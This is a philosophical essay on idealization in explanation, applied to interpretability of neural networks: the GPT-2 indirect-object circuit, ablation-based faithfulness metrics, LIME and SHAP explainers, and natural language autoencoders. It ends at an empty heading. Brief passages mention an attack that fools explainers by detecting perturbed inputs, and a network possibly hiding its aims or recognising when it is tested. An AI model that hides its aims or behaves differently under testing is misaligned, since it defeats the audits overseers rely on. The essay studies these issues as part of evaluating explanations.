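Strevens calls the result an explanatory kernel. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the kernel has to balance generality, accuracy and cohesion. The cohesion requirement prevents us from making an explanation more general just by adding an unrelated alternative. "Either a brick hit the window or a singer shattered it with a high note" is more general than the statement about the brick and still entails the break, but it combines two unrelated processes. In *Comments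 on Michael Strevens's Depth*, Ned Hall singles out cohesion and causal entailment as the two concepts that need scrutiny. He raises problems for causal entailment and suggests a repair.

Once the kernel is complete, a modeller can idealize by saying something false about a detail that the procedure removed. The falsehood is harmless because the entailment never depended on that detail. Strevens thinks it can also help the reader. A reader who finds no mention of collisions in an account of a gas may wonder whether the author forgot them. If the author says that molecules never collide, which everyone knows to be false, the reader learns that collisions don't matter to the explanation.

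### Running the procedure on a gas

Strevens uses the example of Boyle's law, under which a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature. The NIST figures for argon and nitrogen let us work through the example numerically. The target is that PV = RT holds to within 1 per cent for a mole of argon at 300 K and 1 atmosphere.

The full model gives the position, velocity and size of every molecule and all the forces between them. We can leave out the individual positions and velocities, since almost any arrangement with the same average energy produces the same pressure. We can't simply leave out the forces, because a model that doesn't mention them doesn't rule out very strong ones. But we can replace them with the weaker claim that interactions change PV/RT by less than 1 per cent. This is true of argon at this pressure, where the change is 0.06 per cent, and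 it is enough for the entailment. The ideal gas law then replaces this claim with the precise but false one that the molecules do not interact at all.

At 100 atmospheres, interactions between atoms change PV/RT for argon by nearly 5 per cent. The loosened statement is false at this pressure, and setting the forces to zero misrepresents a factor that makes a difference.

Nitrogen at 100 atmospheres is a harder case, because dropping either the pair term or the three-molecule term alone pushes the result outside the 1 per cent limit, but dropping both leaves it within 0.3 per cent. Whether these details make a difference therefore depends on whether one removes them singly or together. The statement "Interactions change PV/RT by less than 1 per cent" is true of argon at 1 atmosphere because the forces hardly act, and of nitrogen at 100 atmospheres because two sizeable effects cancel. Cohesion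 arguably requires a separate explanation for each gas.

Philosophers still argue about what we learn from the ideal gas law. Doyle, Egan and colleagues place Strevens between those who think radical departures from the truth need not prevent understanding and those who disagree.

### From deleting statements to ablating parts

The obvious counterpart for a network is to ablate everything the account omits and see whether the target behaviour survives. If it does, the omitted parts seem to make no difference. (Sullivan builds rules for judging idealizations on the same idea of entailment.)

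Ablation differs from Strevens's deletion in two ways. After a statement about a molecule is deleted, the model simply no longer describes the molecule. A network can't run with a gap in it, so a researcher who ablates a head has to replace its output with some value, and the choice of value can affect the result. Ablating a head also changes the inputs to every later part of the network, and those parts may respond, whereas deleting a statement doesn't change the system being described.

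### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Both differences matter for the circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wanted to explain how it correctly completes a sentence like "When Mary and John reached the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They built their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

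They measured the logit difference, which is the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the scores are converted to probabilities. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The network scored the right name higher on 99.3 per cent of the prompts.

The researchers proposed that the network finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads.

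| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Pass on the same information by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Use that information to steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
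| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if somebody ablates the Name Movers |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. This technique replaces one head's activity with its activity on a sentence with different names. It lets the change directly reach only a chosen later part of the model and holds all the other heads at their original values. They first tested each head's direct effect on the output, which identified the three Name Movers. The same test on the Name Movers' inputs identified the S-Inhibition heads, and they continued this way back to the names. The total of 26 depends partly on the team's choices. They picked the eight backup heads with a threshold they call arbitrary, and another version of *Interpretability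 in the Wild* lists 28 heads.

To test the circuit, the researchers ablated every head outside it, and the heads inside it at positions where they have no role in the account. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This average keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes information about which name repeats. Setting outputs to zero removed both and gave noisy results.

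They left the MLPs running throughout. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, meaning the wrong name now had a higher logit than the right one. This is the reverse of the nitrogen case, because the removals do serious damage only in combination. The MLPs therefore make a difference, but the account includes almost no explanation of how. Strictly, the test supports only the claim that these 26 heads and all the MLPs together produce the behaviour.

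### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole network, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit with everything else ablated.

A circuit C is faithful to the network M if F(M) − F(C) is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the network's preference for the right name. The omitted heads make no difference if the target behaviour is that the network prefers "Mary" on average, but they do make a difference if the target is the strength of that preference to within a few per cent.

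A circuit can pass this test and still miss half the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and either one is enough to produce the output. Each of them alone would be perfectly faithful. Completeness guards against this by asking that the circuit and the network stay alike when researchers damage both in the same way. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

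should be small. There are too many sets to try them all. Sets that the team picked at random, and whole classes of heads, gave small gaps. A search designed to find bad cases produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original preference. The sets it found mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

Minimality requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K changes the logit difference. For example, after two other Duplicate Token heads are removed, removing the third lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37 per cent of the network's original logit difference. Two of the backup heads each change it by only about 1 per cent, and only after many other heads have been removed.

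Minimality is more lenient than Strevens's procedure, because a head can qualify by mattering only in a damaged network. Backup heads contribute little to the output of the intact network, so Strevens's procedure would probably delete most of them from an explanation of that network. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that lacked the backup heads, the Negative Name Movers and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the network's, closer than that of the full circuit. Some of that closeness seems to come from opposing effects that cancel out, since removing the two Negative Name Movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the network's 3.56, and removing other heads lowers it again. The smaller circuit did worse than the full one when the team damaged it at random or one class of heads at a time.

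### How the test depends on the target

*Interpretability in the Wild* became a standard test case, and later researchers varied nearly everything about the original experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and changed only the method of ablation. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, replaced activity with that from a single other sentence instead of an average, and ablated at every position instead of the specified ones. Depending on the combination, the circuit recovered from less than 0 per cent to more than 100 per cent of the network's logit difference. A negative figure means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and a figure above 100 means it favours the right name by a larger margin than the network does. The median was well over 100 per cent for the version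 the researchers considered closest to the original hypothesis.

The figure also varied greatly from one sentence to the next, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers probably come from sentences on which the network is nearly undecided, since the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's average gives 98 per cent, while calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging them gives 538 per cent.

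Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, not that faithfulness scores are meaningless. They examined a tiny network built to run a known program, which reports the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing that connection's activity with its activity on another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, but setting it to zero ruins the output. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether the account has to explain how the network works out positions. Likewise, replacing activity with its average over sentences with other names is appropriate for explaining why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" rather than "John". To explain why it outputs a name at all, Miller and colleagues recommend setting activity to zero.

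Testing a wider range of inputs can undermine the account even when the list of heads stays the same. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the last clause, so that both names occur twice, and then another so that "Mary" occurs three times. The proposed algorithm should fail on these prompts, because discarding every repeated name leaves none.

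| Prompts | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The network performed worse on the new prompts but still favoured "Mary". The circuit's performance hardly dropped, and Nainani and colleagues traced its success to the ablation, which had in effect given it the answer. In the whole network, an important S-Inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive unablated information only from the second "John", so they always mark "John" as the name to avoid.

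When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92 and 85 per cent of the connections in common. They take this as evidence that the circuit generalizes well. That seems right for the circuit's parts, but the rule "discard the repeated name" does not generalize, because the network behaves differently from the rule on the new prompts.

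Heads outside the circuit matter if the explanation is also meant to cover the network's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts of the original kind and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. When they replaced the other heads with average values, the circuit agreed with the network on 99.5 per cent of a sample of the prompts that the network got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong, which means the circuit gave the correct answer on most of the network's errors.

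Mistakes tend to be close calls, where a small inaccuracy can change the answer. To check whether this explained the gap between agreement on errors and agreement on correct answers, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank in some other tasks, but it persisted in every configuration of the indirect-object circuits. They then searched for missing parts and added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 fresh prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind never raised agreement on errors above 41.3 per cent.

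Some of the added heads carry information about the object that changes hands. When the researchers substituted information from a version of the sentence with "snack" as the object, the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 network errors that the added heads had allowed it to reproduce. So whether John gives away a bone or a snack considerably affects when the network fails, though it barely changes the network's average success.

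Others act at the position of the correct name. Wang and colleagues had not traced this route because they expected that position to carry little task-specific information. This was a reasonable guess when the goal was to explain average success, but restoring the information there was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 errors. Two of the five heads involved were already in the circuit as Duplicate Token heads, with a role at a different position.

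### Do more details make a better explanation?

The extended circuit reproduces more of what GPT-2 small does, but the summary "find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other" is much easier to follow. Philosophers of science have long disputed which kind of account explains more.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that a mechanistic explanation gets better, other things being equal, as it includes more relevant detail. They are responding to the charge that defenders of detailed mechanistic explanations value detail of any kind. On their account, a detail is relevant if it helps explain why a phenomenon occurs rather than some stated alternative. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend sparse models. They argue that a description of how parts are connected can explain a behaviour even if it omits nearly everything about the parts themselves, and that leaving out the specifics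 makes the organization visible.

These positions nearly agree once the fact to be explained is fixed. For example, the fact might be that GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" on the original prompts. One of the Name Movers is in layer 10, but the network would still prefer "Mary" if a head in layer 11 did the same job, so neither side has a reason to mention the layer. Both would mention that the repetition of "John" steers the Name Movers away from that name, because the preference would disappear without that step.

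What remains is a disagreement about details that matter a little. For a target that includes errors, the 63 additions are relevant, and on Craver and Kaplan's view they improve the explanation. Levy and Bechtel could accept that the additions are relevant and still leave them out so that readers can see the organization. At that point the two sides differ over whether being easy to grasp makes an account a better explanation or only a better way of presenting one. Somebody judging an account of a network can often postpone the question by asking for both versions, provided that the short one states what it omits. (Whether an account improves by covering more kinds of case is a separate matter, which belongs with explanatory depth.)

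Robert Batterman and Collin Rice also defend sparse models, but deciding which details are relevant doesn't settle their dispute with the mechanists. They ask why systems with very different parts behave alike, and they answer by showing that the differences are irrelevant. They don't think it is enough to list the causes the systems share. Sullivan classifies their view as a non-causal form of minimalism.

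Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and network size, although different components carried it out. No description of GPT-2 small alone, however detailed, could explain that constancy. But explaining it is different from explaining the behaviour of one network, and the indirect-object circuit is so far weak evidence of constancy. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

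### Suppressing a real difference-maker

Strevens's defence covers falsehoods about details that make no difference, but Angela Potochnik argues that scientists also idealize away causes that do make a difference. On her view, most phenomena result from many overlapping causal patterns, and researchers interested in one pattern will set aside even strong influences that belong to others. The resulting model is false about these influences, but it can still reveal the pattern the researchers want to understand.

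The three-step account of GPT-2 small fits her description. It leaves out the Negative Name Movers, which push against the right answer, even though removing them raises the circuit's score by nearly a third. A defender of Strevens can reply that the account is only meant to explain which name the network prefers on average. Removing these heads only strengthens that preference, so they make no difference to its direction, and leaving them out doesn't misrepresent anything relevant.

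The reply works in this case, but if researchers may narrow the target whenever a test goes badly, no omission will ever count as a fault. They therefore need to choose the target before they run the ablations. The narrower target also won't suit users who want to know when GPT-2 small will pick the wrong name, because they need an account that includes the object of the sentence. Potochnik's description is more accurate for that purpose. The three-step account describes a real pattern but omits a real influence on the model's output, so its defenders have to say what it omits and what it is still good for, and can't justify it by claiming that the omissions don't matter.

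### Self-repair and Rice's objection

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three Name Movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over the copying. The Negative Name Movers also pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one began to push towards it. The researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages robustness to damage, but they did not test this.

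Compensation of this kind is called self-repair. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that later components partly make up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured drop after an ablation is therefore roughly

drop = what the head contributed − what other parts added in response

and a small drop can mean either that the head did little or that its replacements did a lot. Hu and colleagues compare work on the zebra finch. Temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers.

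The Name Movers do most of the copying in the intact network, so the 5 per cent drop understates the difference they make. Strevens's procedure avoids this mistake because it deletes a statement from the explanation and leaves the part itself in place. A true account of how the intact network arrived at "Mary" includes the Name Movers. If the statements about them are deleted, the account no longer entails the answer, because the backup heads it describes are still mostly inactive. Path patching comes close to this in practice by holding the other heads at their values from the intact run, so they can't compensate. Under that test, each of the Name Movers had a large effect.

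Rice's objection also involves parts that do not act separately, but they are parts of the account rather than the network. He argues that the false assumptions in a scientific model are often what make its mathematics work. The result then depends on true and false assumptions together, so nobody can credit it to the true ones alone. The experiments with two Marys are an example. Ablation treats most positions in the sentence as if they carried only average information, and the circuit gets the answer right because of this false assumption.

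The account can still be tested. Nainani and colleagues exposed the problem by running the circuit, including its ablations, on prompts it was not designed for. Researchers also need to remove details in groups, as the MLPs show, and sometimes one at a time, as the nitrogen example shows. But Rice's objection does rule out dividing up the credit afterwards. The 87 per cent figure applies to the 26 heads, the untouched MLPs and the average values taken together, and it does not mean that 87 per cent of the account is true.

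## Telling an idealization from a misleading account

An account can match most of a network's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Critics of explainable AI raise this objection to methods that explain one system by building a second, simpler one. For example, a lender might decide on loans with a black box, a system whose workings nobody can follow, and use a separate program to supply the reasons. The critics call such reasons rationalizations because they fit the decision but may not have influenced it.

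### The rationalization objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare. She wants designers to build systems that people can interpret from the start. Her central argument, quoted in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, is that an explanation that matched everything the black box computes would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues added that such explanations need not be the actual reasons for a prediction, or even causally related to them. They used the term "ersatz understanding" for people's false belief that they understand the black box better than before.

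In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises. The "explainer" is the second, simpler system.

1. The explainer does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. The explainer is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explainer with both faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

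Such explainers therefore probably give too little understanding to be useful. Read literally, the first premise adds nothing to the second, since two systems that ever give different outputs for the same input compute different functions. But Fleisher also means that the explainer uses a different procedure. This is a separate fault, since two systems can use different procedures and still give the same outputs, as two sorting programs can.

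### LIME and a refused loan

Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016 to explain single decisions. Suppose a lender's network refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income and anyone with more than five loans, though nobody has worked this out. An applicant with two loans earns £40,000 and owes £17,000, or 42.5 per cent of her income, and the network refuses her. LIME generates many copies of her application with altered figures and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original:

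score = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × number of loans

Among similar applications, the decision changes where debt reaches 40 per cent of income. The formula therefore counts a pound of debt about two and a half times as heavily as a pound of income, in the opposite direction. Nearly all the heavily weighted copies have far fewer than six loans, so w₃ is close to zero. The applicant receives a bar chart with long bars for debt and income and almost no bar for the number of loans.

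Fleisher's first two premises are true of this formula. The network applies two separate cut-offs, whereas the formula adds up weighted numbers. The formula would give a good score to someone who earns £100,000, owes £20,000 and has six loans, but the network would refuse them. Still, the applicant can learn something true from the chart. She would have got the loan if she had owed about £1,000 less or earned about £2,500 more, but having one loan instead of two, with the same total debt, would not have helped.

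### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law has both faults, yet students who learn it gain some understanding of gases. He also cites a model of food sharing among vampire bats, which feed other bats that failed to find blood that night. The model treats sharing as a repeated game between two bats, in an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false of real bats, but the model shows how returning favours can pay off in the long run.

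He gives three signs that a deliberate falsehood is an idealization rather than a distortion. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to understand. It marks a factor as irrelevant, often by setting it to a value that a competent reader will recognize as false. It also focuses attention on one causal pattern by leaving out others, even when the omitted causes make a real difference. The bat model, for example, leaves out the chance involved in sexual reproduction because including it would make the benefits of sharing harder to see.

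According to Fleisher, LIME shows all three signs. Its formula is simple, its near-zero weights mark features as unimportant, and its restriction to small changes picks out the pattern an applicant can use. LIME has also exposed faults in models, as when Ribeiro and colleagues used it to show that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks explainers of this kind could never provide understanding, but it does not show that they usually do. The third premise is a claim about what is probably true, and we can't judge that from examples of successful models with both faults without knowing how many unsuccessful ones there are. Fleisher concedes much of this. He treats the signs as defeasible evidence, and only in models that also predict well and have other familiar merits. He grants that successful uses of these methods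 may be rare so far, partly because different methods often disagree about which features mattered.

### Sullivan's five stages

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that such methods are meant to idealize, not that they succeed. The Dutch nitrogen model, for example, counted nitrogen from roads only within 5 kilometres. This limit simplified the calculation, marked distant road pollution as negligible and focused attention on the remaining sources, so it arguably had all three of Fleisher's signs of idealization. But it still attributed too much of the nitrogen to farms.

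Adding molecular interactions back to the gas law hardly changes its results at low pressure, but adding distant road pollution back to the nitrogen model changes its estimate of how much farms contribute, which is what people wanted to know. The same cut-off might be harmless in a study of how one road affects the land beside it.

Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, checks an explainer in five stages.

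| Stage | What to ask | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for? | To understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different decision next time |
| Practice | What kind of idealization is this, and what justifies it? | Minimalist: it should distort only what made no difference |
| Ideals | Which values govern the practice? | Simplicity, and isolating the difference-makers |
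| Rules | How can somebody test whether the explainer meets those values? | Remove the number of loans and see whether the refusal stands |
| Presentation | Will users understand its purpose and limits? | The applicant should know that the chart covers only small changes |

An explanation can fail because its content does not suit its purpose. If the lender's network relied mainly on race, an explanation of the refusal would have to mention race, but mentioning it would not be useful in advice on getting a loan next time. Sullivan allows such advice to leave out the main reason as long as nobody presents the advice as the explanation. Good advice also depends on facts outside the network. Changing jobs might raise the applicant's income but end her long record with one employer, which another lender might also consider.

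Presentation matters more here than in physics. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, but most loan applicants know nothing about linear approximations and will take a missing bar to mean that the number of loans never counts. Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that a simplified explanation can mislead laypeople if nobody tells them how it differs from the full one, but that telling them can bring back the overload the simplification was meant to prevent. An expert could guide each person through the differences, but this would cost much more.

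### Three rules and a verdict

Sullivan derives three possible rules from Strevens's view that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference. Let b(x) be the black box's output for input x, and let e(x) be the explainer's output. X is the full set of features of one input, and I is the set of features the explainer treats as irrelevant.

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every x
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I
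- Prob: P(rule(x)) > t for every x

Map requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box on every input, whatever the reasons. Elimination requires the black box to reach the same decision when any features the explainer marked as irrelevant are removed. Prob relaxes either rule so that it only has to hold with a probability above a threshold t. In the loan example, the formula fails map because of the person with six loans. It passes elimination for the original applicant because her debts lead to a refusal whatever number of loans is substituted.

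Sullivan applies the rules to LIME and to SHAP, which uses cooperative game theory to divide credit for an output among the features. She cites tests by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which even the best method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. Both methods therefore fail the map rule. They might pass the rule's probabilistic version if the threshold were low, but she thinks that even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low to support a claim about causes.

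Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. But Dylan Slack and colleagues had hidden a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, which suggests that these methods would not reliably pass such a test. LIME can be fooled this way because it learns from altered copies of applications, and a system that detects the copies can treat them differently from real ones. Sullivan concludes that the leading methods, judged as minimalist idealizations, probably distort some difference-makers too.

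Taken literally, map is too strict. A simple explainer that passed it could replace the black box, which brings back Rudin's argument, and the ideal gas law fails it because the law is slightly inaccurate even at low pressure. Map is a reasonable test only if it specifies the output, the tolerance and the range of inputs. For LIME, that range should be cases similar to the one it explains. Elimination is too lenient because an explainer that treats nothing as irrelevant passes. The rule should also require the explainer to keep only what matters. Prob needs a specified range of inputs too. For a fixed network and a single input, map either holds or fails, so the probability depends on which inputs are sampled.

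Sullivan suggests using LIME, SHAP and other methods together as a multiple-models idealization. This offers some protection against manipulation, because Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a settled way to combine conflicting results, and seeing several explanations at once can confuse users.

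According to Räz, recent results suggest that interpretable systems can predict about as well as black boxes from tabular data, and people should prefer them where they do. A loan application is largely tabular data, so Rudin's advice to use an interpretable system seems right for the lender. But no comparably interpretable system does what a large language model does, and explaining such a model still requires a simplified account.

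### Applying the rules to a circuit

For a circuit, the explainer is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the features to remove are the parts the account omits. Running the circuit alone removes all those parts at once, so map tests only one of the many removals that elimination covers. A circuit that passes this test can still fail when only some of the omitted parts are removed, because two omitted heads might cancel each other out, like the two corrections for nitrogen. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small omits 118 of the network's 144 attention heads, so researchers can test only a sample of the possible removals.

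If the output is whichever of the two names scores higher, the circuit fails map. The figures that Zhang and colleagues reported imply that the circuit agrees with the network on about 98.8 per cent of the original prompts, so it could pass the probabilistic version of map with a threshold of 0.95 on prompts chosen at random. But it would fail at any useful threshold on the prompts that the network gets wrong, because the circuit and the network seldom agree on them.

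High agreement is weak evidence about the mechanism. The rule "output the name that occurs once" includes no heads, but it agrees with the network whenever the network is right, which is on 99.1 per cent of the prompts. This rule therefore does slightly better than the circuit. Elimination is more informative because it tests claims about particular parts, but it tests only the parts that the account leaves out. None of Sullivan's rules tests claims about the parts an account keeps, such as the claim that S-Inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name.

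Researchers can test such claims by intervening on the network. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. On their account, the network activates a feature for Texas and uses it to reach "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the network answered "Sacramento". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) regard this kind of test as the best available standard, because a wrong account would tend to predict effects that fail to appear. They add that the test reduces the dependence on a substitute but doesn't remove it, because the features come from a transcoder.

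### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

A natural language autoencoder produces explanations without such a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in 2026, using two adapted copies of the network under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h, taken from a single layer, into a short English description. The reconstructor reads the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training tries to make ĥ close to h, and the developers report the fraction of variance explained:

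1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. Three Claude networks scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures how well a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly states what the activation does. In their example, the description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the network is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from those words alone, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the network is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

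The developers' own experiment gives this argument some support. They removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt it more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help reconstruction by being close to the subject, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest. But the trends were noisy, and the experiment did not cover claims about what the network was doing.

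The developers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and they used other methods to support every finding in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld reply that such support is lacking where people most want it, as with a network that may be hiding its aims. For example, the descriptions suggested that a network recognized when it was being tested, and this measure changed as expected when the developers made the prompts more realistic. But a state that only tracked artificial wording would change in the same way. Šekrst and Geld are right about the experiments so far, though researchers could try to separate the two explanations with realistic tests and artificial prompts that are clearly not tests.

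### Whether falsehoods are part of understanding

Fleisher's reply assumes that false models can provide understanding, but philosophers disagree about what the falsehoods contribute. Catherine Elgin calls the useful ones felicitous falsehoods. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she argues that modellers ought to neglect what a good model leaves out, because too much information hides patterns. She says the patterns are real, but many appear only under idealizing assumptions. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she says that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand fluid dynamics. On her view, understanding belongs to a whole network of commitments, which must be grounded in fact and respond to evidence but need not be true in every part.

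Others deny that falsehoods are part of what people understand. Lawler (2019) defends an extraction view in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, on which a false model helps people reach truths, and only those truths belong to the content of their understanding. Kareem Khalifa and Sullivan likewise deny that falsehoods get any epistemic value from the understanding people gain. The virial series shows that interactions hardly matter in a gas at low pressure, without anyone having to pretend that they are absent. Elgin could reply that the simpler equation makes the pattern easier to see, but that may only make the falsehood a useful tool. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* proposes reading Elgin in this way.

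Both sides can reject the rationalization objection, since both allow that people can learn from false models. The extraction view is still useful for judging an account. The summary "find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other" lets us extract the truth that, on the original prompts, GPT-2 small nearly always prefers the name that occurs once. But we can't extract the rule itself, because the network doesn't follow it on the prompts that repeat both names. If the defenders of an account can't say which conclusions are safe to draw from it, they haven't shown that its falsehoods are harmless. Elgin could accept this too, because she holds that understanding must respond to evidence.

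### What a partly faithful account still supports

A partly faithful account supports different conclusions about the network and about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a network to predict a phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They write this as f ← h* ← g*, where f is the phenomenon, h* the network and g* the explanation. Scientists can measure how reliable h* is by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and how faithful g* is by comparing it with h*. Neither comparison tests whether the network reaches its outputs in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so that would remain unknown even if both matches were perfect.

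The same gap affects circuits. A completely faithful account might show that a lender's network predicts default from people's postcodes, but it would not show that living in a particular postcode causes anyone to default. Oh and Jin conclude that such an account can suggest hypotheses about the world if existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems or the possibility of an experiment gives scientists a reason to take them seriously. Hu and colleagues also hold that establishing what a network's mechanisms reveal about the world ultimately requires evidence from outside mechanistic interpretability.

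Claims about the network itself are easier to check because researchers can intervene on it directly. Šekrst and Geld treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and would score a description by how many of its predictions come true when researchers alter the activation. They also want each report to separate the words that identify an activation from any claim about what it does. An untested claim can still help researchers decide where to look next, but in an audit of a network suspected of deception, Šekrst and Geld would keep it out of the record until it passed an intervention test.

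## Measuring how far the account departs from the network

The share of an account's predictions that hold when researchers intervene on the network depends on which parts of the network they match to which parts of the account, which interventions they try, and how they score predictions that are nearly right. Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework that requires researchers to state these choices. They use it to compare a simple description of a system with a detailed one by testing whether matching interventions have matching effects.

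### Causal models and allowed interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and equations that determine some variables from others. The remaining variables, such as a network's inputs, get their values from outside. Suppose a network is supposed to add three numbers a, b and c, each of them 0 or 1. An account of how it does so might be this causal model:

s = a + b

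y = s + c

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If all three inputs are 0 and an intervention sets s to 2, the account gives an output of 2, although a + b is still 0. A neural network is also a causal model, in which the variables are the activations and each unit's formula is an equation.

Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, also attach a list of allowed interventions to each causal model. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign that may run either or both of two advertisements. A simpler causal model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but fixing one person's vote has no clear counterpart among the group totals, so they don't allow it. Three variables should not be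 merged into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

Every abstraction leaves out some differences, and Beckers and Halpern grant that judging which ones are inessential is partly subjective. But they think an earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues, allowed too much to be left out. It let people choose how to translate interventions separately from how to translate states, which could hide real differences between two systems.

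### Aligning an account with a network

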